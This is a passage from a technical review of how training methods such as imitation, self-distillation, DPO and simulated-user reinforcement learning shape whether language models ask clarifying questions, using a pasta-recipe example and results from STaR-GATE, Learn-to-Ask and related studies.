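The remedy is to treat the model's outputs as interventions, a term from the study of causation for setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. The belief becomes *P*(*z* | *h*, do(*a*), *o*), which is proportional to *P*(*z* | *h*) × *P*(*o* | *h*, *a*, *z*). The user's reply *o* still counts as evidence, and its meaning still depends on the assistant's message *a*. But the assistant no longer treats the fact that it said *a* as evidence about the user.

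An ordinary language model has no built-in way to avoid treating its own turns as clues to the user's hidden intent, *z*, so Ortega and colleagues train it to do so. The model writes a turn, and an expert who knows *z* then supplies the turn the expert would have written at that point. The model is trained to predict the expert's turn, but its own turn stays in the history and the conversation continues from there. Because the model wrote its turns without knowing *z*, they are no longer a clue to *z* in the training data, and the model learns to rely on the user's replies.

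The procedure resembles DAgger, an older algorithm in which an expert shows what to do in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. DAgger was designed to fix mistakes that come from unfamiliar situations. More data or a better model can also reduce those mistakes, but more data doesn't remove the bias from hidden information.

Recorded conversations are hard to use for this because if the model writes something different from the recorded turn, nobody knows what that user would have said next, and a recording from another user may involve another intent. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can be enough, but their proof assumes infinitely many recordings of infinite length. In practice, they let the learner collect its own experience and use it to infer the hidden variable. A simulated user avoids these problems because it can answer whatever the assistant writes,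 and the trainer knows the user's intent throughout.

### Why the expert's advice can still be wrong for the learner

Correct beliefs about the user don't make the model ask questions. An expert who knows that the user is vegetarian will write the aubergine recipe as the best next turn, even if the assistant in the conversation hasn't found out the user's diet. The model learns an average of such recommendations, this time weighted by a correct belief about the user, but none of them contains a question.

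Ortega and colleagues point out that sampling from this average amounts to Thompson sampling, which means drawing one possibility at random from the current belief and acting as if it were true. This works for the slot machines because the model gets feedback after each of twenty pulls. Even then, Vuorio and colleagues note that the strategy may take many steps to do well and isn't guaranteed to identify the hidden variable as quickly as possible, which may require deliberate exploration. Someone who wants one pasta recipe for tonight would have to receive a wrong one before the model could use their feedback to correct its guess.

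Advice on the learner's own conversations therefore helps only if the expert says what an assistant that has seen *h* but not the user's intent should write. This would be a question about diet after the opening request and a recipe after the user's reply.

Recent work on mathematical reasoning shows the same limit. In on-policy self-distillation, a student model writes its own solution and is trained to match the next-token probabilities of a copy that also sees a reference solution. Although this gives the student expert feedback on its own text, Hossain and colleagues show that the best it can learn is still an average of the copy's predictions over the hidden information.

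They also measured where the teacher's extra knowledge matters. They cut off solutions written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model and had the model continue them with and without the reference solution in view. When the original attempt had failed, continuations reached the right answer 77% of the time with the reference solution and 37% without it. When the attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. Over 70% of the training text came from attempts that hadn't reached a correct answer, where the teacher relies most on what the student can't see. Restricting training to attempts with a correct final answer gave gains of 3.2 to 3.8 points across three model sizes, while the gain from standard self-distillation fell from 3.05 points at the smallest size to 0.14 at the largest.

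The same filter would probably not work on hidden preferences. A correct attempt at a maths problem usually means the student had the information it needed, because it can derive the solution from the problem. The recipe imitator can't work out the user's diet from the request, so a lucky guess of carbonara would pass the filter as easily as a recipe chosen after asking about the diet.

A teacher that sees the solution can also change how the student writes. In studies reviewed by Robert and Qader (2026) in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, such a teacher gives less probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student stops using them. In one of these studies, the scores of models trained to reason at length fell by up to 17% in relative terms. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that removing expressions of uncertainty hurts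 performance in mathematics but helps in chemistry. None of this work measures clarifying questions, but the mechanism is similar to the one in the recipe example, since the student learns to sound as sure as someone who has information it lacks.

The mismatch can also grow over a long text. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) measures how much probability a fully informed teacher gives to tokens to which the student assigns low probability. In solutions of more than 1,024 tokens, this share rises substantially over the last 40% of the text, because the teacher still favours tokens that lead to the reference solution after the student has departed from it. Robert and Qader describe one remedy, in which the teacher sees only the first half of the reference, without the answer, so that the student has a target it can reach.

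### Training on answers written with the persona in view

The most direct test with simulated users is an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see what it contributes. The full version of *STaR-GATE* fine-tuned the assistant on its best conversations, followed by final answers it had written from those conversations. In the ablation, Andukuri and colleagues replaced those answers with reference answers that GPT-4 had written from the persona.

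The ablated version gave the reference answers a slightly higher log probability than the full method did. GPT-4 judged usefulness by reading the persona and choosing between the trained model's answer and the original model's. The ablated version's win rate fell below 50% and then settled at 50%, so training had not made its answers more useful. The full method's win rate reached 72% after two rounds.

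Andukuri and colleagues attribute the difference to invented details. In one example, Zara, an astrophysicist, asks how to prepare for a job interview. In reply to a question, she mentions her research station in the Andes and her love of sailing. The model's answer uses some of this correctly, but it also invents details, calling her a writer and suggesting she practise with "your pet python, Nimbus".

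GPT-4's own answer for Zara shows where such details come from. It compares unexpected interview questions to the enigmatic letters she has been receiving, which are in her persona but which she doesn't mention in that conversation. A model trained on many answers like this learns that good answers mention something personal that the user never said. It has no access to that detail for a new user, so it picks one from the details in its training data, just as the recipe imitator picks a diet.

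The averaging formula also applies here, with a longer conversation history. The questions had already revealed part of the persona, but the model still guessed the rest. Asking some questions therefore doesn't keep an assistant from learning to guess if it copies answers based on more than those questions uncovered. The full method avoids this because its final answers came from a model that was given only the conversation.

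The ablation doesn't test whether the model stops asking questions, because the prompt required an open question at every turn before the final answer. The explanation also rests on reading examples, not on a count of invented details across the test set. Style could have contributed too, since GPT-4 had to keep its reference answers to ten sentences, while the original model often wrote long numbered lists, and a judge may prefer the longer answer. Each win rate comes from about 300 comparisons, so the standard error is nearly three points, which is small enough to separate 50% from 72% but too large to say much about the dip before it.

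### When copying does not lead to guessing

Copying works when the request makes the intent clear. If someone asks for "a vegetarian pasta recipe", the other diet is very unlikely, so the average is nearly the same as what the demonstrator would write for this user. At 99% certainty, even an imitator that samples its reply matches the diet 98% of the time. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about observations that contain enough information to identify the task. Robert and Qader take a similar rule from robotics, where a self-driving agent that sees only camera images can learn from one that knows the exact layout of the scene, because the images show most of what the teacher knew. This is probably why imitation produces useful assistants for many everyday requests.

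A guess that is almost always right can still be a bad choice if the rare mistake is serious. In the allergy example, 2% of users can't eat nuts, and an informed demonstrator gives everyone else the nut dish. A sampling imitator therefore gives the nut dish 98% of the time, whether or not the user is allergic, and scores about 0 on average. Always giving the nut-free dish would score 0.8, and asking would score 0.896. The imitator rarely gives the nut-free dish because the demonstrator gave it only to allergic users.

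A model may also have learned a habit of asking questions from ordinary text before fine-tuning. The formula describes a model that has fully fitted its examples, and a short training run might leave some of that habit in place. But fine-tuning can change such habits a lot. When Andukuri and colleagues trained a version of their model on questions alone, it kept asking them when it was supposed to give the final answer. Any questions the model still asks after training on answers would also come from its earlier habit, and they wouldn't be especially likely to appear where they help most.

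Even so, a small remaining chance that the model asks a question matters for later reinforcement learning, which can only reward questions the model sometimes asks. If that chance has fallen to one in 1,000 and the trainer samples eight conversations per group, fewer than 1% of groups will contain a question to compare with the guesses.

The argument fails if the demonstrator doesn't know the intent. The demonstrator's replies then depend only on *h*, so averaging over intents leaves them unchanged and a good enough learner can reproduce them exactly. Weihs and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent with a limited field of view had to find a goal. Agents performed almost optimally when they copied a teacher that could see exactly as far as they could. They did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further, although the largest differences in vision weren't always the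 most harmful.

A demonstrator who sees only what the assistant sees has a reason to ask about the user's diet. If the demonstrator does ask, copying them could teach the assistant to ask as well. But a demonstrator who answers a bare request for pasta with a carbonara recipe is guessing, and the assistant will copy the guess.

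## What recorded dialogues and ratings of single replies teach about asking

Many human helpers don't know what the user wants when a conversation starts. A waiter or a pharmacist hears the same vague request an assistant would get, asks a question or two and then helps. Companies store many such conversations, so fine-tuning on them looks like a way to avoid the imitation gap.

Suppose that when a customer asks only for pasta, 60% of waiters ask about diet and the other 40% recommend the carbonara. A model fitted to these dialogues will then ask 60% of the time. It also learns how people word such a question, which topics usually matter with food, and how to use the reply.

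A model trained to copy the waiters doesn't learn what a question is worth. If 30% of customers are vegetarian and each question carries a penalty of 0.1, asking scores 0.9 and guessing scores 0.7. The waiters ask 60% of the time, so copying them scores 0.82, and the training doesn't push the model to do better. In a steakhouse where 2% of customers are vegetarian, asking gains only 0.02 before the penalty, so the model should just answer. It should also just answer on a phone line where the penalty is 0.4. But it still asks 60% of the time in both places, because the training loss measures only how far its text departs from the waiters'.

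Recorded conversations are a less clear guide to when to stop asking questions. A model can learn from them when helpers usually stopped, but they don't show whether one more question would have helped.

### Copying a rule that asks

Imitation can work very well when the demonstrator's questions follow from what the assistant can see. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) built a game from an existing set of shopping dialogues. A customer asks something like "What size is that jacket?", and the assistant gets a list of the objects the customer might mean, with their brands, prices, sizes and positions. It can ask about one attribute at a time, up to three times, or name an object. Naming the right object adds 1 to the score, naming a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. The customer is a script that always answers truthfully.

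The examples came from a program that is given the correct object. It asks about whichever attribute best splits the remaining candidates, and names the object once only one is left. It uses the correct object to fill in the customer's replies, but chooses each question using only the list and the replies so far. The assistant also has both, so there is no imitation gap.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.486 per request, less than the 0.584 it would have scored by never asking. It asked something in 52% of the cases that needed no question and in only 26% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers of further service, such as adding the coat to the customer's cart. After fine-tuning on the program's decisions, it asked about every ambiguous request and no clear one, stopped after the right number of questions 98% of the time, and averaged 0.938. Two reinforcement learning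 methods that started from this fine-tuned model scored slightly lower, at 0.926 and 0.918. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, which trains a small add-on to choose between asking and answering, scored 0.940.

In this game, deciding whether to ask is unusually easy. A clear request comes with a list of one object, so the assistant only has to check whether the list has more than one, and 150 training episodes were nearly enough to learn this. Choosing good questions took far more data. On requests that needed several questions, accuracy was 33% with 150 episodes, 71% with about 11,000, and 88% once the researchers added 18,600 artificial episodes.

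Khebour and Krishnaswamy argue that a model trained this way can't adjust to the penalty for asking a question, because its loss treats an unneeded question and a wrong answer as the same kind of mistake. The argument is sound, but they ran the game with only one penalty, 0.1, and a modest change wouldn't have exposed the weakness. With two candidates left, a guess earns 0 on average, while a question followed by the right answer earns 1 minus the penalty, so asking is better whenever the penalty is below 1. Above 1, the trained model would keep asking and score lower than if it guessed. Demonstrations by someone who weighed the penalty would prevent this, but only for the penalty that person had in mind.

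### Questions written with the answer in view

Good recordings of people asking questions are scarce, so trainers often have a model write the dialogues. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, did this for writing tasks that professionals in 25 fields had described, such as a plan for teaching maths to seven-year-olds. The assistant saw the goal and the source material, but not the procedure to follow or the required format. A simulated user knew both and answered up to five questions. GPT-4o then wrote the document, and a judge model checked it against a list drawn from the hidden format. GPT-4o was the writer in every condition, so differences in score should come from the questions.

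Fine-tuning on model-written dialogues lowered the score from 0.51 to 0.47 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded questions whose answers drew on hidden information, raised Qwen's score to 0.65.

This poor result doesn't test the idea of copying people who ask, because the model that wrote the example dialogues had the hidden parts in its prompt. For instance, it had the information that the maths plan needed pop-up quizzes, so it could steer its questions towards them. An assistant that copies such questions without this information learns what informed writers ask on average, much as the recipe imitator learned which dish they recommend on average.

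The drop is also small and uneven. Huang and colleagues report scores for three broad fields, and the fine-tuned models beat the untuned ones in two of the six comparisons. They claim statistical significance only for the reinforcement-trained model's lead.

Their examples suggest that copying taught the fine-tuned GPT-4o to ask well-formed questions on typical topics. It asked whether the teacher had "any specific learning outcomes or goals", which adds little here because the request for the maths plan already listed the national curriculum's goals for the year. The reinforcement-trained model's questions, such as "How can I structure lesson plans to build on existing knowledge", more or less ask the teacher to do the planning. Three annotators preferred its questions to those of OpenAI's o3-mini in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%, but they were judging how inspiring a question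 would be in a brainstorming session. A teacher who wants a finished plan may judge the questions differently.

An informed writer can still produce useful examples if the procedure forces it to ask. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, started from full profiles of film viewers, which a language model had written from their rating histories. They turned each profile into training examples in four steps:

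1. Gemini 2.0 sorts the facts in the profile from general (favourite genres) to specific (a taste for silly humour).
2. It writes a question that would bring out each fact.
3. A program deletes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty.
4. Each partly emptied profile becomes an input, and the question about the fact that just disappeared becomes the reply to copy.

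Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned to reverse this process. It started with an empty profile and asked a simulated viewer up to ten questions. Fine-tuning raised the overlap between the profile it rebuilt and the true one from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, two measures that count shared words and phrases. The model also learned to ask about broad topics first, such as genre and decade.

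Part of this gain may come from a shared style. The researchers fine-tuned the simulated viewer on the same generated questions, so it was well prepared for the kind of question the trained model asks. But the trained model also did better with an untuned simulator, so a shared style can't explain the whole gain. No real viewers took part, and the score measures how much of the profile was recovered, not whether the viewer would get better recommendations.

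Seeing the profile also affects which questions Gemini writes. It asks one viewer about animated musical dramas only because that viewer's profile mentions a limited interest in them. A model trained to copy such questions learns which facts tend to appear in profiles, which is a reasonable guide to what to ask a stranger. But every example is a question, so the model never learns to choose between asking and answering. The evaluation program ends the conversation after ten questions or once the profile is complete, and checking for completeness requires access to the full profile.

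### Pharmacists and meetings

The objection is about people who asked because they didn't know. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing it. It used 2,000 real dialogues, 1,600 of them for training, in which pharmacists questioned patients about their symptoms. The model had to label each of its replies "continue" or "stop".

Besides plain copying, they tried a method called Learn-to-Ask. At every turn, a 32-billion-parameter model reads the rest of the dialogue and lists the important facts that the pharmacist went on to collect. The assistant then writes several candidate questions. A question scores 1 if it targets one of those facts precisely, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 otherwise. It earns credit only if the assistant also correctly labels whether to continue or stop. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring candidates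 more likely. The method needs no simulated patient, because the assistant never receives a reply to its own question.

The table shows the average question score and how often each model stopped once the pharmacist had nothing left to find out:

| Training | Question score, 7B model | Stopped correctly, 7B model | Question score, 32B model | Stopped correctly, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 16% | 0.50 | 52% |
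| Copying the pharmacists | 0.40 | 74% | 0.43 | 87% |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 0.42 | 36% | 0.23 | 87% |
| Learn-to-Ask | 0.67 | 93% | 0.64 | 88% |

Copying the pharmacists' dialogues made the model's questions worse but made it much better at deciding when to stop. Stopping improved because the text it copied included "stop" labels, which a model had worked out by reading the rest of each dialogue. The trained model therefore didn't have to infer when to stop from how the conversations ended. It still learned only when these pharmacists stopped, which tended to be within three to five turns.

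Wei and colleagues explain the worse questions by noting that two experts may collect the same facts in different orders. Copying ties the model to the next question in one particular recording, while Learn-to-Ask gives credit for any fact the pharmacist asked about later. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison favours Learn-to-Ask because only its training maximised the kind of score used in the evaluation. With only 1,600 dialogues, it is also hard to know how much of the loss in question quality would disappear with more data.

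Wei and colleagues at Alibaba also put a model trained with this method into a service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. They report that it collected complete information in 93% of conversations and that 88% of its questions were good. Conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in past data from a service staffed by people. These are the company's own figures, and a purchase doesn't show that the patient got the right medicine. The company also ran a four-week live test with a control group that used an older model, but the purchase comparison doesn't use that group.

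In their other experiment, Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on questions that people had asked for their own reasons, taken from transcripts of academic, business and public policy meetings. It scored 0.57 on the writing tasks, compared with 0.51 untuned and 0.47 after fine-tuning on model-written dialogues. This supports the view that real questions from uninformed people are better training material than invented ones. But the model trained on meetings learned through preference tuning, while the one trained on model-written dialogues learned by copying them, so the method may account for some of the difference. Preference tuning also needs a worse reply to compare with each question, and Huang and colleagues don't explain where those replies came from.

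Even real helpers often know things the transcript leaves out. People in a meeting may have worked together for years, and a waiter can see whether a customer is in a hurry. When their questions depend on such knowledge, the imitation gap reappears in a milder form, because the model has to copy a decision to ask without seeing what prompted it.

### The reply to a question nobody asked

Stored conversations sometimes come with a score, such as a customer's rating, which could show what a question was worth. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, multiply each conversation's contribution to the fine-tuning objective by its reward *r*. Let π₀ be the policy that produced the stored conversations τ, and π the model in training. Since *u* ≥ 1 + log *u* for any positive *u*, setting *u* = π(τ)/π₀(τ) gives, for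 rewards that are never negative,

E_π[*r*(τ)] = E_π₀[*r*(τ) π(τ)/π₀(τ)] ≥ E_π₀[*r*(τ) log π(τ)] + constant.

The right-hand side is ordinary fine-tuning with weights, so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum for the expected reward.

In the recipe example, suppose the stored helpers asked about diet in 10% of conversations and recommended carbonara in the rest. Asking gets a total weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and guessing 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the fitted model asks 0.09/0.72 = 12.5% of the time, only slightly more than the stored helpers did. A second version from Mukherjee and colleagues subtracts the average reward, here 0.72, and divides by the standard deviation. Before the division, asking has a weight of +0.18 and guessing −0.02, so training keeps moving probability towards asking for as long as it runs.

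Their experiments don't test this on clarifying questions, despite the title. The simulated user follows a script in which it poses a problem, encourages the model to think harder and then requests a final answer, so there is no hidden preference to discover. The results do show that the weights can make better use of stored conversations. On one set of school science questions, the second version answered 80% correctly, compared with 70% for Andukuri and colleagues' method of fine-tuning on only the best conversations. The second version had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 settings.

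No choice of weights helps with a question that never occurs in the data, because a log contains replies only to the questions that helpers asked. In the allergy example, asking about nuts is worth 0.196, but if no recorded waiter asked, the log doesn't show who would have said yes. The scoring in Learn-to-Ask has the same problem, since it counts a question about a fact the pharmacist never collected as irrelevant. Wei and colleagues suggest penalizing conversations that end without a question about allergies, even where the pharmacist left it out. That would work, but the knowledge would come from whoever wrote the rule, not from the recordings.

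Questions that helpers asked routinely cause a related problem. Wei and colleagues mention that doctors often check for pregnancy before they choose a medicine. If pregnancy counted as a target, the model could earn credit by asking every patient about it. They therefore keep such general facts out of the targets, which prevents the shortcut but also means the model gets no reward for asking when the question is needed.

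Logs can also mislead about questions that do occur in them. Suppose a waiter recommends the carbonara to customers who look sure of themselves and asks the others about their diet. Half of the customers look sure, and the recommendation is right for 95% of them. It would be right for only half of the others. The log shows an average score of 0.95 for guessing and 0.9 for asking, but it doesn't record how anyone looked, so training on these scores favours guessing for every customer. Always guessing would score about 0.73 on average, compared with 0.9 for always asking.

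A simulated user can answer any question, so the trainer can run the same hidden intent twice, once with the question and once without, and compare the results. But a model makes up every reply. Wei and colleagues object that simulators for expert fields are hard to build and that a policy trained on one may fail with real people. The objection is stronger for medicine, where a simulated patient has to describe symptoms that fit together, than for a request about pasta, where the simulated user only has to be consistent about not eating meat. But without a simulator, their own evaluation outside the live service could only check whether a question resembled what the pharmacist went on to ask, not whether a patient's answer would have helped.

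### What a rater sees

After imitation, chat models usually go through preference tuning. In its simplest form, a person or another model sees a request and two possible replies and picks the better one, and the conversation ends there. For the pasta request, one reply might be a complete carbonara recipe and the other "Do you eat meat?" The recipe looks like a finished answer, and a rater who isn't the user doesn't know whether the user eats meat. Khebour and Krishnaswamy suggest that rating single replies may be a reason models ask so few questions, since the rating doesn't count the better reply that the user's answer could make possible.

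Better raters would not entirely solve the problem. Suppose the users themselves were the raters and could foresee exactly how each conversation would end. Meat-eaters would prefer the recipe, which scores 1 for them, to the question, which scores 0.9. Vegetarians would prefer the question, which scores 0.9 for them, to the recipe, which scores 0. Guessing would then get 70% of the votes, even though asking scores 0.2 higher on average. A vote records which reply is better but not by how much, so a meat-eater's small annoyance counts as much as a vegetarian's ruined dinner.

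Training on these votes with DPO would strongly favour guessing. With 70% of pairs favouring the guess, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin *m* of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The margin is β times the change in the log odds, so at β = 0.1 the odds of guessing over asking grow by a factor of (7/3)¹⁰, which is about 4,800. A model that used to ask half the time would end up asking in about one conversation in 4,800. Real training stops well short of a perfect fit, but it moves in this direction. Numerical scores would avoid the problem, because 0.9 and 0.7 are the correct averages, but a rater would have to know how the conversation turns out to give those scores.

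Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for the effect in models of that time. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, a model read the conversation so far and wrote its own version of the next message. GPT-4 then labelled three ways of checking or showing understanding: clarifying something the other person had said, acknowledging it, and asking a follow-up question. "Clarifying" is narrower here than in the training work, so many of that work's clarifying questions would be labelled as follow-ups here.

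On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain one of these acts. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%. People asked for clarification in 3%, and GPT-3.5 never did. A prompt meant to correct this raised the model's rate of follow-up questions to 42%, well above the human rate. Agreement with people on when to ask them also rose, from about 0.12 to 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model now asked for clarification a few times, but agreement with people on when to do so was still no better than chance.

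To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning doesn't improve this behaviour and that preference tuning erodes it. Their figures for two versions of the open model Mistral on emotional support are mixed. The preference-tuned version asked fewer follow-up questions than the one with only supervised fine-tuning (16% compared with 20%) but acknowledged the other person more often (19% compared with 12%). Both versions asked for clarification in under 1% of messages. The margins of error for the follow-up questions overlap, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

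Those models are now old, but newer ones also often fail to ask. GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns on average in Dai and colleagues' shopping task, and the untuned Qwen model in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's game asked no question in response to about three in four ambiguous requests. Neither study varied how the models had been rated, so these results don't show that ratings are the cause.

Preference tuning doesn't have to discourage questions. Huang and colleagues used it to train their meetings model, presumably with the human questions as the preferred replies, and the model's questions led to better documents than the untuned GPT-4o's questions did.

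## Rewarding a question by how the conversation ends

The benefit of a clarifying question such as "Do you eat meat?" comes a turn or two later, so several research groups continue the conversation with a simulated user, score how it ends, and reward the questions based on that score.

Rewarding a question by how the conversation ends keeps the hidden intent out of the example replies. The assistant writes these replies itself from the visible history, and only the simulated user and the scorer see the intent. The intent affects which replies training makes more likely, but not their content.

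### Keeping the best of ten conversations

Andukuri and colleagues built a simple version of this in *STaR-GATE*. Each round of training has four steps:

1. For each pair of task and persona, the assistant and the simulated user hold ten conversations. Each runs for one to three questions, with the length set at random.
2. The trainer keeps the conversation that makes GPT-4's reference answer most probable to a frozen copy of the original assistant.
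3. The current assistant reads that conversation and writes its own final answer, without the persona or the reference answer.
4. The trainer fine-tunes the original assistant on the questions from the kept conversation and on this final answer.

The newly trained assistant then holds the conversations for the next round. Write *t* for a task, *u* for a persona, *s* for a conversation and *g* for the reference answer. The objective is

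*J*(π) = Σₜ Σᵤ E[log π₀(*g* | *t*, *s*)],

where the average runs over conversations between the assistant π and the simulated user. Because the scorer π₀ is frozen, the assistant can raise its score only by having better conversations, not by changing how it predicts answers.

The tasks are everyday requests such as "What type of wine goes best with steak?" There are two training sets, each pairing 250 tasks with 50 personas, for a total of 25,000 pairs. Another 50 tasks and 10 personas make 500 test pairs. Training rounds alternate between the two sets, and each round simulates 125,000 conversations and keeps 12,500.

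The trained assistant reached a 72% win rate after two rounds, but better questions alone explain little of it. When the original model wrote answers from the trained assistant's conversations, their win rate over answers it wrote from its own conversations was only 57% after two rounds and 50% after three. Most of the gain seems to depend on the trained assistant also learning to use the replies.

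Some of the improvement in the training score comes from conversations that would help with almost anyone's request, rather than from learning about the particular user. In one control, the simulated user answered from somebody else's persona. The reference answers still became more probable over the rounds, though they stayed much less probable than with the right persona.

The training data includes the assistant's own final answers so that the assistant doesn't forget how to answer. Formally, they take the place of a penalty on moving too far from the previous round's answers. The version trained on questions alone ended up asking questions constantly, and its win rate fell over the rounds. For example, when it should have given Zara, the astrophysicist, her interview advice, it asked how she planned to bring her hobby of sailing into the conversation.

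The trained assistant also did somewhat worse when the user was played by a model it hadn't trained with. Its win rate was 65% after two rounds with Mistral 7B as the user, and peaked at 62% after one round with Gemma 7B. The assistant may have adapted to Mixtral's way of replying, or the smaller models may be worse at playing a person. Andukuri and colleagues suggest training with several role-players.

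A strong demonstrator may not be necessary. In an exploratory test, Llama 3 8B was used for every role, including writing the reference answers, and reached a 65% win rate after one round, compared with 66% when GPT-4 wrote the reference answers.

All of this is supervised fine-tuning, which can also be described as reinforcement learning. The basic reinforcement learning update follows the average of *r* ∇log π(*s*), where *r* is the reward of conversation *s*. If *r* is 1 for the conversations the trainer keeps and 0 for the rest, this is the same as fine-tuning on the kept ones. Who wrote the text and what they could see matter more than the distinction between imitation and reinforcement learning. When Andukuri and colleagues replaced the assistant's own answers with GPT-4's persona-based answers, the gain disappeared even though the loss function was the same.

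### Learning from the worst conversation too

*STaR-GATE* keeps only the best of every ten conversations, so the assistant never learns which questions to avoid. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) also keeps the worst. It first fine-tunes on the best conversation, as *STaR-GATE* does, and then uses DPO to make that conversation more likely relative to the worst. The DPO loss has separate terms for the questions and the final answer, with the answer term weighted twice as heavily.

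With Mistral 7B, the trained assistant's answers beat the untrained model's 83.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for *STaR-GATE*. With Gemma 7B, the figures were 81.5% and 77.8%. The contrast between good and bad questions contributed most of the improvement. Removing it lowered the Mistral win rate to 77.5%, while removing the separate treatment of the final answer lowered it to 81.0%.

DPO without the initial fine-tuning scored 61.3% and 56.6%, much worse than *STaR-GATE*. Dou and Liu attribute this to noise in the simulated conversations.

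GPT-4 is also a noisy judge. It tended to favour whichever answer it read first, so *STaR-GATE*'s win rate with Mistral was 82.0% in one order and 65.7% in the other. Dou and Liu average the two orders, which improves on randomising them. But in both studies GPT-4 still writes the reference answers and judges the results, so an assistant may gain by sounding like GPT-4. After two rounds, the questions kept improving by the log-probability measure, but answer quality stopped rising steadily.

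### How a lucky guess can win

Training only on the assistant's own replies does not guarantee that it learns to ask. Suppose the pasta assistant can answer straight away, and it asks about diet 10% of the time, offers carbonara 63% of the time and the aubergine dish 27%. The trainer samples ten conversations for each user and keeps the best.

Asking scores 0.9, and suggesting the right dish without asking scores 1. For a meat-eater, the right dish is carbonara, and the trainer almost always keeps it. For a vegetarian, it is the aubergine dish. There is a 96% chance that at least one of the ten conversations contains a lucky guess of aubergine, which the trainer will keep. The kept replies are then nearly the same as those of an informed demonstrator, so the assistant learns to guess.

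The assistant wrote every reply without access to the user's hidden intent, but the trainer used that intent to pick the best conversation. A method that optimizes the average reward across all users avoids this problem, because asking a question scores higher on average than answering with carbonara. Picking the best conversation separately for each user ignores that average.

*STaR-GATE* largely avoids the problem because its prompt requires a question at every turn and its score has no penalty for asking. The trainer also selects the conversation before the assistant writes its final answer, which prevents it from selecting one for a lucky recipe, but not for a lucky question. Suppose asking about sailing scores 1 for the 10% of users who sail and 0 for everyone else, while a general question scores 0.6 for all users. If every set of ten conversations contains both questions, the assistant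 will learn to ask about sailing 10% of the time, even though that question scores only 0.1 on average.

### One simulated user for each answer

A more direct solution is to compare replies by how well they serve a range of users. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) does this for short factual questions. One of its examples is "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 named two players in the Saudi football league, while Gemini named an American quarterback.

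For each query, they collect the answers that human annotators gave and create one simulated user per answer. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The assistant writes six candidate clarifying questions, and a companion model writes one direct answer.
2. Every simulated user replies to every question in a way that fits the answer they want.
3. A model reads each exchange and answers the query.
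4. Each question scores the share of users who end up with exactly the answer they wanted. The direct answer gets the same kind of score, except that everyone receives the same answer.
5. DPO trains on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring replies. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Zhang and colleagues call the resulting labels double-turn preferences because they depend on the turn after the user's reply. In the football example, asking which sport the user means can satisfy both users, while either direct answer satisfies only one.

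In the recipe example, this method would score carbonara at 1/2 and asking at 1, so asking would win. But it would give the same scores in a steakhouse where only 2% of customers are vegetarian, because it uses one simulated user for each answer, no matter how common that answer is. The tie rule is also the only penalty for asking, so a question that helps one user out of four wins even if it annoys the other three.

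Averaging over simulated users helps only when a query has more than one. Only about 10% of the queries in the main training set have several annotated answers, so the ranking for the rest depends on a single simulated user. For those queries, a clarifying question ranks above a wrong direct answer if the user's reply helps the assistant find the right answer, whether or not the query was ambiguous.

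The researchers tested the method on 1,960 queries. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls both when the assistant misses answers people wanted and when it gives wrong ones. All the assistants in the table except the one in the top row ask one question every time:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Copying example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
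| DPO with a reward model for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO with the probability of the wanted answer | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| DPO with double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the gain over single-reply preferences as 4 to 5%, though it ranges from 4.4 to 5.6 points. The gain supports the argument that raters who see only the question can't tell how useful it will be. The reward model slightly lowered the score for Llama 3, even though it was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies.

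The method in the fourth row scores questions roughly as *STaR-GATE* does. It nearly matches the double-turn method on Llama 3 but does much worse on Llama 2. Checking the answer the assistant gives seems more reliable when there is a short correct answer to check against.

Asking also helped on queries with only one right answer. For Llama 2, F1 on these rose from 25.4 with direct answers to 38.3 with clarifying questions, a larger gain than on the ambiguous queries. If there is nothing to disambiguate, the improvement probably comes from hints in the simulated user's replies, since that user already knows the answer and a real user usually doesn't. Zhang and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that questions help in general.

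Zhang and colleagues guard against the most obvious leaks. In the evaluation, where GPT-4 plays the users, they discard any reply that contains the answer the user wants and count that attempt as wrong. This filter removes only literal copies of the answer, so hints can remain. In training they use a smaller, fine-tuned simulator, partly so that the assistant doesn't adapt to one simulator. They don't describe a filter for the training simulator.

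### Learning when to answer directly

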